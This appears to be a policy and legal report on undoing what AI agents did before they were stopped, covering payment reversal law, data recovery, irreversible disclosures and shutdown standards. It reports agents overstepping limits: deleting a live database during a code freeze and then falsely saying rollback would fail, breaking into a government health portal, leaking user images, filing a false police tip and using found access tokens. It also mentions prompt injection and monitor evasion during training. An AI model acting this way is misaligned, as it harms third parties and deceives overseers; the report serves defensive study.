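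American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. This would help the customer with the printer, but it is one company's commitment and does not cover unregistered agents.

Bank transfers offer less protection. A wire transfer is usually final once the banks have accepted it. The US Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network behind most payroll and bill payments, allows a reversal within five banking days, but only for errors such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. These errors don't include buying something the firm didn't want, if the agent paid the right supplier the right amount.

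On a blockchain, no bank or card network can reverse a final entry. The sender gets the money back only if the recipient sends a new payment. Some companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze those held at an address, which stops the recipient from spending them but doesn't by itself repay the sender. A court can order repayment if somebody can identify the recipient.

| Payment method | Before the payment is final | Afterwards |
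|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The merchant can cancel the charge | The cardholder can seek a chargeback on set grounds, within a deadline |
| ACH transfer | The sender can cancel if its bank has time to act | A reversal is possible for a few kinds of error |
| Wire transfer | The sender can cancel if its bank has time to act | The bank must agree, or a rule of the payment system must allow it |
| Blockchain payment | A built-in delay may allow cancellation | The recipient must send the money back |

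### Cancelling an accepted payment order

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which every US state has adopted in nearly the same form, governs wire transfers and most business payments between banks. It defines a payment order as an instruction to a bank to pay someone, and Section 4A-211 sets out when the sender can cancel one.

Before the bank accepts the order, a cancellation works if it arrives in time for the bank to act on it. The version Iowa enacted lets the sender cancel orally, electronically or in writing. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a security procedure, such as a digital signature, the cancellation must also pass that procedure unless the bank waives it. A firm could therefore be unable to cancel a payment if it disables its only key for signing payment instructions because its agent holds a copy. The firm's separate authority for cancelling orders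 should cover payments too.

Once a bank has accepted a payment order, the sender can cancel it only if the bank agrees or a rule of the payment system allows it, as BankersOnline's *Reversing a Domestic Wire Transfer* (2006) explains. Even then, if the bank has already passed the payment on, the cancellation takes effect only if the bank also cancels its own order to the next bank. Once the payee's bank has accepted, section 4A-211 permits cancellation only if the original order was unauthorised or if a sender mistakenly paid twice, paid someone who had no right to the money, or paid too much. The payee's bank can then try to recover the money from the payee under the general law of mistake. A sender that asks for a cancellation after acceptance may have to pay the bank's costs, including its legal fees, even if the attempt fails.

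These rules don't address switching off the agent. Even the sender's death doesn't cancel a payment order unless the bank knows of it in time to act.

The same article makes it hard for a customer to recover a payment from the bank by arguing that nobody authorised it. Goodwin notes that an unauthorised order generally still binds the customer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The customer can avoid being bound by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source the customer controlled. A firm that gave its own agent a payment key would struggle to prove either.

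LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019) calls the cancellation rules "quite bank-friendly". It discusses a Pennsylvania case in which a hacker tricked a law firm into wiring $580,000 for a nonexistent client. The defence of these rules is that banks move large sums quickly and cannot investigate the purpose of each payment. When an agent issues the order, however, the customer has less time to notice a mistake before the bank accepts it.

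### The bank's right to rely on access the customer gave

Consumers get more protection under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from personal accounts. It covers debit cards and many transfers, but not the purchasing firm's business account.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Paragraph (m) makes an exception if the consumer gave that person a card, code or other means of access. The person's transfers then do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer allowed. In the official commentary's example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave, and the consumer is fully liable for the excess.

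Who pays therefore depends on the time of notice. In a hypothetical case, a customer gives an agent access to her bank account and tells it to spend no more than $200. The table is based on the assumption that the exception applies to the agent and that the customer gets nothing of value from the transfers.

| Time | Event | Position between customer and bank |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent transfers $900 | Customer liable |
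| 10:00 | The customer withdraws permission in the agent's app | The bank has received no notice |
| 11:00 | A leftover task transfers another $900 | Customer liable |
| 12:00 | The customer notifies the bank | The exception ends |
| 13:00 | A second leftover task transfers another $900 | Bank liable |

The customer bears $1,800. If she had told the bank at 10:00, she would have borne only the first $900, even if the bank had failed to block the later transfers. Revoking the agent's permission in the app matters for engineering reasons, but it doesn't limit her liability unless the app notifies the bank.

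eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a customer's liability for a thief's transfers to $50 if she reports her lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss. If she reports it later, the limit rises to $500. She can face larger losses if she fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

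Under the liability section, a customer has given notice once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, whether or not a particular employee receives the message. A letter counts as notice when she posts it. Paragraph (m) has no timing rule, but a court would probably apply the same approach. A customer who sends the bank a clear message at 10:00 should therefore keep her protection even if nobody opens it until noon.

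#### Whether the rule covers AI agents

The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software is not one. A customer could argue that the exception therefore doesn't cover an AI agent, but this probably wouldn't help, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If there is no such person, the customer has no claim under the regulation. If that person is the company that provides the agent, the exception probably applies, because the customer gave the company access.

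The customer has a stronger argument when an attacker has hijacked the agent, because the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when somebody obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. But an attacker who plants instructions on a web page may never obtain the customer's password, since the agent already has it. It is an open question whether this counts as obtaining access by fraud.

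No regulator appears to have applied the exception to an AI agent as of November 2026. A nominee for a senior Treasury post declined to say who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that regulators have privately indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) argues that customers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Banks would benefit from this reading, but it follows the commentary closely.

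Under terms that JPMorgan Chase will introduce in January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Wells Fargo's terms, effective on 24 November 2026, treat all transactions an agent initiates as authorised. Before the customer gives notice, such terms mostly repeat Regulation E. After notice, using them to make the customer pay would conflict with the regulation, which allows an agreement to reduce the customer's liability but not increase it.

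Banks also have to be able to act on a customer's notice. National Law Review advises them to have staff record the agent's name and provider when a customer revokes its access, and to consider replacing credentials and resetting registered devices on request. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, a bank that only records the revocation cannot tell which later transfers to refuse.

### Recovering deleted or altered data

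Changes to data can be easier to reverse than payments, because a backup, if one exists, can restore the data exactly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a software-development platform. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

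The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to a saved state, would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the records. He still lost working time, and he could have lost the data if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company announced that it was separating development databases from live ones. This was a better safeguard than the code freeze, which worked only if the agent obeyed it.

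Restoring an old copy also discards later work, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. If a company copies its database at midnight and an agent deletes the database at 13:40, restoring the copy loses 13 hours and 40 minutes of work. Many databases can reduce this loss by keeping a log of every change and replaying it up to the moment before the deletion. The copy and the log must be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access, or the agent could delete them too.

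Altered data can be harder to repair than deleted data, because people may not notice the change. Suppose an agent lowers 300 prices in a shop's database on Monday and an employee discovers this on Thursday. Restoring Sunday's backup would erase three days of orders, so the shop needs a log of the old prices. Even after correcting every price, the shop may have to honour sales made at the wrong ones, because repairing the database does not cancel its contracts with customers.

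### Errors in automated contracts

Under Section 10 of UETA, the uniform state law on electronic contracts, if two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.

The other ground for avoiding a transaction protects people who deal with machines. Suppose a customer types 100 instead of 10 when ordering mugs from an automated shop. She can avoid the order if the shop's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the shop promptly when she learns of the error, take reasonable steps to return the mugs, and not have used or benefited from them. A confirmation page that displays the quantity and lets her change it would normally defeat her claim.

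This protection suits AI agents poorly because it covers only an individual's own error in dealing with another party's software. It would not cover the purchasing firm if its agent ordered 100 chairs instead of 10, because the firm is not an individual and its own software made the error. A consumer using a shopping agent could argue that the agent is merely her tool, so its error is hers. The shop would answer that she made no error herself, and the wording favours the shop.

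If neither rule applies, section 10 leaves the outcome to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. A buyer can usually get out of a contract because of its own mistake only if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A supplier that normally sells the firm ten chairs might have reason to question an order for 10,000, but less reason to question one for 100.

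### Cancellation windows between organisations

Organisations whose agents deal with one another can agree in advance on how to undo mistakes. Because neither side can reverse a committed act alone, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose such an agreement in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report written for the Australian government. Before committing, the two agents would exchange a structured acknowledgement of the terms that a person can review. A clearance period would follow, during which the principals could step in. For high-value commitments, the agreement would also set a cancellation period and a standard of evidence, and name an arbitrator.

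In one example, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, and the agent negotiates for several days. The company then notices that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its own system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical option is then the marketplace's dispute process. Commit-time authorization, which checks the agent's authority when it closes a deal, would have stopped the purchase, and a cooling-off period would have given the company a chance to cancel it.

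The supplier might reasonably object to a long window, because a buyer that can cancel free of charge for 48 hours can reserve stock, watch the market and cancel if the price falls. The supplier would then bear the price risk without compensation. A fee would discourage this, as would limiting free cancellation to acts outside the agent's recorded authority. The second option requires the buyer to show what that authority was, which could lead to another dispute. Reid and colleagues offer an analytical framework and do not test their proposals, so the right length for a window remains unknown.

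A two-party agreement also leaves out others who may have caused the loss. In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, published principles in which they criticised existing dispute procedures for not involving everyone concerned, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The company that provides the agent may have the best record of what happened, but it has no formal role in a dispute between a customer, a merchant and their banks.

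### The $4,800 invoice

Suppose the firm paid the invoice by wire transfer from its business account, using a security procedure it had agreed with its bank, and the payee's bank had accepted the payment by 14:00. Regulation E doesn't apply to this transfer.

If the firm authorised the agent to pay invoices of up to $5,000 that match a purchase order, and this invoice met both conditions, the payment stands. It discharged a debt the firm would have had to pay anyway. If the goods are faulty, the firm has a claim against the supplier under their contract, just as it would if an employee had paid.

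In the other scenario, the firm had limited the agent to $2,000 per invoice, so the payment was outside the agent's mandate. The bank can probably still rely on the security procedure. The firm should ask the bank to request the money back, but the bank doesn't have to agree. What the firm can recover from the payee then depends mainly on whether the firm owed the money.

| Agent's mandate | Did the firm owe the money? | Probable outcome |
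|---|---|---|
| Covered the payment | Yes | The payment stands |
| Did not cover it | Yes | The payee can usually keep it, if it didn't know of the mistake |
| Did not cover it | No | The firm can reclaim it from the payee, if it can find the payee and the payee can pay |

In the second row, the firm loses little except control over when it pays. In the third, it may lose the full $4,800 if the invoice was fake and the sender has disappeared. It could then claim against the company that provided the agent, arguing that the agent exceeded its authority. Goodwin says existing law does not settle such disputes, so the result would depend heavily on the contract. If the invoice had been paid by card, the firm might also have been able to seek a chargeback.

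### What records can settle

A technical standard can help with these disputes by making sure the evidence exists. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, expect payment disputes to depend increasingly on what the principal authorised the agent to do. Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect it and keep records of each transaction.

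For the invoice, a standard could require a signed copy of the mandate in force at 13:40, including the spending limit. It could also require separate timestamps for the payment instruction, the bank's acceptance, the revocation and the receipt of any notice, because who pays depends on the differences between these times, which a single "cancelled at" field would not show. The harness could store the reversal deadline for each payment method, so an employee who opens the record at 14:05 sees which bank to call and how much time is left. For changes to data, it could store the time and location of the last usable copy.

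Records help less when the instruction is vague. Wagner and Mushahwar describe a consumer who asks an agent to find the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair he would never have chosen. Even with a perfect log of his words and the purchase, he and the shop could disagree about whether he authorised it.

A standard also cannot choose who should bear the loss. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Wells Fargo's terms assign the risk to the customer, while American Express has offered to bear some of it. The same timestamps and signed mandates would work equally well under all three arrangements.

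## Disclosures that cannot be taken back

A refund would reverse the $4,800 payment made at 13:40, but if the supplier who received the price list at 13:55 sends it back, its staff still know what they read. Emailing the list also creates another copy each time, so the supplier can forward it to ten people and still have it. Nobody keeps a record of every copy, so the firm may never learn how many there are.

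The firm can still limit the harm, because much of it comes from what people do with the information later. Its options depend on what the agent disclosed and who has it.

| What got out | What still helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A password, token or key | Replacing it | Anything somebody did with it first |
| A file sent to one known recipient | Deletion on request | What the recipient has read or passed on |
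| A file behind a shared link | Closing the link | Copies that visitors downloaded |
| Personal or commercial information in unknown hands | Notice to those affected, and damages | The information itself |
| A false statement | A correction to everyone who received it | Decisions people have already based on it |

Some commercial information falls between the first and fourth rows. The firm can make a disclosed price list less useful by changing its prices, but it can't change who its customers are.

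### Reading, sending and false information

An agent can read files it has no right to see, send its principal's information to outsiders, or tell outsiders something false. AI companies reported incidents of each kind in the autumn of 2026.

The reading case began when OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI wrote in an email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

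Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health portal without authorisation, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI told Information Age for *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Services Australia at least knows which company to ask to delete the information. Until the agency fixed the security flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it.

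On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had put images from ChatGPT users online, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. The agents sent 53 images to image-hosting sites, where anyone with the unlisted links could open them. The hosts had removed most of them by the time PetaPixel published *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026). OpenAI said it couldn't notify the users because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images back to them.

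Removing names from training data normally protects users, but here it also meant that nobody could warn them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem* cites sources who told Reuters that the process may not always remove all identifying information, and OpenAI has not said what the images showed, so it is unclear how much the process protected these users.

The false statement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, an ABC report carried by The Pulse of NH. The police system flagged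 the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The police also said they had no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

The tip to the Philadelphia police revealed no secret, so there was nothing to delete or keep confidential. The police needed a correction before anyone acted on the tip. If a detective had already questioned an innocent person because of it, a correction would have ended the inquiry, but the person would still have been questioned.

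### How long the affected organisations waited

Each organisation learned of its incident more than 11 weeks after it happened. The delay was the time the company took to find the incident plus the time it then took to tell the organisation.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company found it | By 12 August, at most 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
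| Company gave notice | 10 September, at least 29 days after that | 7 October, 9 days after that |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

The often-repeated figure of 84 days for Australia appears in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga. That count probably combines the US date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email. The figure of 72 days reported for Philadelphia is correct, but it covers only the time until Anthropic found the tip.

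A deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident would shorten only the delay after discovery. With a 72-hour limit, Philadelphia would have heard six days earlier and Australia at least 26 days earlier. Faster detection would have helped Philadelphia much more. Even immediate disclosure can't happen until somebody notices the incident. After the disclosure, a spokesman for the US Federal Trade Commission said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", according to iTnews' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*.

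Late notice can also leave the affected organisation without evidence. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, according to TechRadar's article. If the Medicare portal did the same, its records of the breach would have been deleted seven days after OpenAI's email arrived. Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, two days before the records would have been deleted. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, when the records would already have been gone.

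OpenAI said in September that there was not yet "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It has since introduced a disclosure framework, and NIST's voluntary incident practices also cover notifying outsiders. Notice should normally go privately to the affected organisation first. Anthropic left the affected agencies' names out of its public report at their request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, as Engadget reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

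### Engineering steps and where they stop working

#### Replacing secrets

Rotating a secret means replacing it. The firm creates a new password or key, switches its own programs to it, and disables the old one. If the firm suspects theft, it should disable the old one first and accept that some programs will stop for a while. It should then check the logs for any use of the old secret between the disclosure and when the secret stopped working.

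Rotating a secret stops the old one from working but doesn't undo what a thief has already done with it. A thief with an administrator's password may have created a second account that still works after the password changes. TechRadar's article advises searching for new app permissions, altered code, automatic notifications to outside addresses, and notes left for other agents. Rotation also fails if the secret was the key to an encrypted file that the thief has already copied, because the old key still opens that copy.

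Sometimes the secret belongs to a third party. In one case Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photo was taken when it found access tokens on a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly. Anthropic can delete its copies of the tokens, but only the map's operator can replace them, and it must first know that they need replacing.

#### Closing links and tracing recipients

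Closing a shared link stops new visitors but does not affect copies that have already been downloaded. If the server's log shows that nobody opened the file, the firm may have avoided a disclosure altogether. The firm has even less control over an email attachment, because the copy is already in the recipient's mailbox and email recall generally works only within the same organisation. Agents should therefore send sensitive files as links that require a login, so that the firm can see who opened them and shut off access.

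The firm can see the first recipients in its mail log, but not whether they forwarded the file. It has to ask them, and their answers may be incomplete. It could give each recipient a slightly different version so that it can trace a leaked copy. That may deter people from forwarding the file, but it doesn't bring back any copies.

#### Clearing memory and derived data

Deleting the original file doesn't remove what software has made from it. An agent may keep a summary in its memory and pass details to another agent. A search index may hold the text as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Someone with the embeddings may be able to reconstruct parts of the original. The harness may have copied the whole file into its logs. A developer can delete all of these if the system records which file each one came from.

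Removing the file gets much harder once a developer has trained a model on it. The reliable method is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive, and quicker methods may leave traces. Backups are a more ordinary problem, because restoring one can bring back a deleted file.

Before clearing anything, the firm should save the relevant records where no agent can read them. Otherwise it could destroy the only evidence of what the agent sent and to whom.

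False information needs the same tracing, since people and programs may have copied it into other records. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how an AI system's scores and labels can enter an organisation's databases as if they were accurate, and keep influencing decisions after the organisation has withdrawn the system. One example is an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag suspicious childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. This is strong evidence of harm that outlasted the system, but it doesn't show how long the wrong labels stayed in the records. If a firm marks every entry its agent creates, it can at least find the entries that need checking.

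### Legal steps and their limits

#### Personal data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

Under Article 33, a controller that becomes aware of a breach must notify the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. If the risk to the people concerned is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too. It doesn't have to tell them if encryption makes the data unreadable to outsiders, or if later steps have removed the high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller must instead make a public announcement or inform them in some equally effective way.

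Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when a controller has processed it unlawfully. If the controller has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies deleted. Under Article 19, the controller must also tell each recipient about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Both duties depend on the controller knowing who has the data. A recipient may also have its own legal reason to keep its copy, and the GDPR doesn't apply to a private individual who saves a picture for purely personal use.

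The GDPR would do little to speed up notice in a case like the Medicare one, even if the portal were in Europe and held personal data. The duty to report would fall on the agency running the portal, which didn't know about the breach. Article 33 also requires a processor, a company that handles data on the agency's behalf, to report breaches to the agency, but that wouldn't cover an AI company whose agent breaks in from outside.

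People can claim compensation under Article 82 for damage caused by a violation. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a shop had handed a customer's credit documents to the wrong person. An employee got them back within half an hour. The court held that fear of future misuse was not enough for compensation if the other person never learned what the documents contained. Fast recovery therefore limited the shop's liability and probably prevented any real harm.

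#### Trade secrets

A firm in the United States can ask a court to stop somebody from using or passing on a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act requires that the information be valuable because it isn't generally known, and that its owner have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A firm that lets its AI agent email confidential files to anyone may struggle to show that it took such measures.

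The Act also covers information received by accident or mistake. Using it can count as misappropriation if the recipient knew or had reason to know that it was a trade secret and had arrived by mistake before materially changing its position, for instance by investing in a product based on the information. Prompt notice therefore has legal effect, even though it doesn't remove what the recipient knows. An injunction binds only the people it names and those who knowingly act with them, so it doesn't bind unknown holders, and no court can restore secrecy once the information is generally known.

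#### Privileged documents

Lawyers have long dealt with documents they send to the other side by mistake. A lawyer's confidential advice to a client is usually privileged, meaning the client can keep it out of court, but disclosing it can forfeit the privilege.

Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) preserves the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent and the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and, promptly, to correct it. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) covers documents handed over in the pre-trial exchange of evidence. Once the sender gives notice of a privilege claim, the recipient must promptly return, set aside or destroy the document and any copies. The recipient must not use or disclose the contents until the court has settled the claim, and must take reasonable steps to retrieve anything it has passed on.

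The recipient's lawyers may remember what they read, but the rule keeps them from using it, which is often enough to protect the client. The rule works because the court knows who the lawyers are and can punish them. If an agent emails legal advice to a supplier in ordinary business, these protections don't apply, because Rule 502(b) covers only disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, and Rule 26 covers only the exchange of evidence. Other law would decide whether the privilege survives.

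### Whether only prevention works

Nothing can make a recipient forget what an agent has disclosed, which is a good reason to require a person's approval before an agent sends sensitive files to outsiders. Later steps can still reduce the harm, however. A firm that replaces a leaked password before anyone uses it may suffer none. The German shop got its documents back unread, and the image hosts' removals at least stopped new visitors from opening those links.

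The Philadelphia tip is weaker evidence for later steps. It did little harm because a spam filter caught it, and the police say a person reviews every tip before investigators act on it. Both safeguards were in place before the tip arrived, and Anthropic's notice came 81 days too late to add anything. If the filter had let the tip through, the review would have been the only protection.

What a firm can do after a disclosure also depends on how it prepared. It can close a link only if its agent sent a link rather than the file itself, and it can trace recipients only if it kept a log. Trade-secret law and Rule 502(b) both protect owners who took reasonable precautions before the disclosure. These measures also make a disclosure less likely.

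### The customer price list

At 14:00 the firm knows of one recipient, the supplier its agent emailed five minutes earlier. An employee should phone the supplier immediately and ask it not to open or forward the list. The firm should then write to say that the list is confidential and that the agent sent it by mistake. It should also ask the supplier to delete the email and to say who opened it, whether anyone forwarded it, and whether any software has copied it into an index or an agent's memory.

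| Supplier's answer | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| Nobody opened the list, and the supplier deleted it | Keep the written confirmation |
| A sales manager read it | Ask for a written promise not to use it, and seek an injunction if the supplier uses it anyway |
| The manager forwarded it to three people | Contact all three and ask each the same questions |
| Nobody knows where it went | Warn the customers, review the prices and consider a claim for damages |

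The second outcome may still cost the firm money. A sales manager who has seen what the firm charges its customers can estimate its profit margin and hold out for a higher price in the next negotiation. If the manager promised not to use the list but used it anyway, the firm would find that hard to prove. The firm may be safer negotiating with another supplier until the prices on the list have changed.

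Whether the GDPR applies depends on where the firm does business and whether the 300 customers are people or companies. The name of a company's buyer is personal data, even though the company's own name is not. If the regulation applies, the firm should record the breach and decide within 72 hours whether to notify the authority. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, cover data sent by accident to a supplier that the controller regularly uses. If the controller can trust the supplier to delete the data when instructed, the risk may be low enough that the controller need not notify anyone.

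The firm may still have to tell its customers. If it promised in their contracts to keep their names or prices confidential, it broke that promise at 13:55. If the supplier deleted the information, the damages would be smaller, but the firm would still have breached the contracts.

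## How a standard could be worded and tested

A contract clause requiring that "the agent can be shut down" would have done little for the purchasing firm, which shut its agent down at 14:00 and still had a queued order, an accepted offer, a payment and an emailed price list to deal with. A useful clause would state what must be true of each of these after the stop, and how somebody can check.

### What official guidance covers

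The most relevant US guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They may also apply to firms that deploy such agents.

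The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

Suppose a hidden sentence on a web page makes the purchasing agent email the price list to a supplier. Under this definition, the email would count as instructed, so it would not be a control incident, even though the supplier would still have the price list. A shutdown standard should apply regardless of what made the agent act, because the person stopping the agent often doesn't know the cause yet.

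Operators should prepare ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and a policy that pairs defined scenarios with automatic responses. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the triggers for a shutdown as unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that have gone down or been tampered with. Operators should therefore shut down an agent they can't monitor, even if it has done nothing wrong. National Law Review lists the steps the operator should then take, none of which concerns an order or a contract: shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove hidden code or channels that could restart the activity.

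In a TechRadar opinion piece, the Mitiga executive objects that the document overlooks outsiders. He says about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also notes that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, machine and network but not the credentials through which a deployed agent acts.

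Other documents cover parts of the problem. MANAGE 2.4, an item in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, asks organisations to have ways to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and to assign responsibility for doing so. SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, is more specific. Control AC-3(8) requires a system to enforce the revocation of access but lets the organisation set the timing. CP-10(2) requires transaction recovery, for example by rolling back a database. This can restore the firm's own records but cannot recover money that another bank has credited. NIST Mapper's *Incident Handling (IR-4)* reproduces the catalogue's control for handling incidents, and IR-9 covers information that has ended up where it should not be. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to single-agent and multi-agent systems.

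The Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to securely decommission or repurpose a system's computing resources. An addendum for agents adds shutting down each agent's processes, decommissioning its data and memory, and removing or repurposing its tools and logs. An agency should first copy the logs somewhere safe, because they may be the only record of what the agent had promised.

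| Guidance | Future actions | Pending commitments | Completed transactions | Irreversible disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 practices | Shutdown, revocation, removal of ways to restart | Only hidden or leftover work that could restart activity | Rebuilding of damaged environments, notice to affected parties | Notice to affected parties |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Deactivation | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
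| SP 800-53 | Revocation of access | No specific control | Recovery within the organisation's own systems | Response to misplaced information |
| Australian criteria | Shutdown of each agent's processes | Not addressed | Not addressed | Removal of the agent's own data and memory only |

### Checks before a restart

The October practices set out the technical checks for restarting an agent, though who may approve the restart is a legal question. According to National Law Review, the operator should rebuild the agent from verified copies of its model, harness and settings, and fix or report any weakness the agent exploited. It should then confirm that the monitors, logs, permission limits, shutdown mechanism and list of outside addresses the agent may contact all work. Finally, it should record the decision to restart and the risk it has accepted.

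The operator should also verify that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying it. ExecutiveGov reports from NIST's May workshop that incidents are hard to reproduce because the same model may behave differently the second time. Replaying the recorded tool calls avoids this problem. The purchasing firm could send the 13:55 email through its new gate, with a test address in place of the supplier's. If the gate holds the email, the firm will know that it stops that email, but not whether it would stop a differently worded one.

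If the incident happened during the model's training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, training that penalises only the misconduct a monitor notices could teach a model to avoid the monitor.

### What respondents asked NIST for

The Future of Life Institute, a policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, asked NIST to make protocols for robust shutdown and containment its first priority. Its submission, *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), ranks standards on reversibility second and identity for groups of agents third. Mallah asks for a single interface through which a user can end any agent, revoke all its credentials and review everything it did. He also wants permissions that expire by default, a limit on how many new agents an agent may start, and human approval for irreversible acts.

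Mallah argues that SP 800-53 and related frameworks remain useful but have three gaps. They assume a system has fixed boundaries and gives predictable outputs. They do not specify whose instructions take priority when a user, a developer and another agent disagree. They also do not address what agents do together, so a buyer could approve every agent individually and still have an unsafe group.

His most debatable request is that monitoring systems for higher-risk agents be able to trigger a shutdown themselves, because agents act faster than people respond. A false alarm could then stop legitimate work. A standard could limit the damage by letting a monitor block new actions but not cancel existing commitments, so that a false alarm would delay some work without causing the firm to break a contract.

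Participants at the May workshop asked for containment based on what an agent is authorised to do rather than which machine it runs on. They also wanted contracts to state each vendor's responsibilities and when the vendor must report an incident.

### What developers and firms do now

Public documents describe how agents act in much more detail than how anyone stops or corrects them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public artifacts: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation and governance frameworks.

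| Feature | Artifacts in which it was clearly visible |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Monitoring records | 37 |
| Where someone can step in before an act | 6 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 |
| A way to challenge what the agent did | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose artifacts with unusually detailed accounts of harnesses, so the sample isn't representative. A developer may also have a rollback procedure it hasn't published. The figures show what a buyer could learn from public sources, not how many agents lack these controls.

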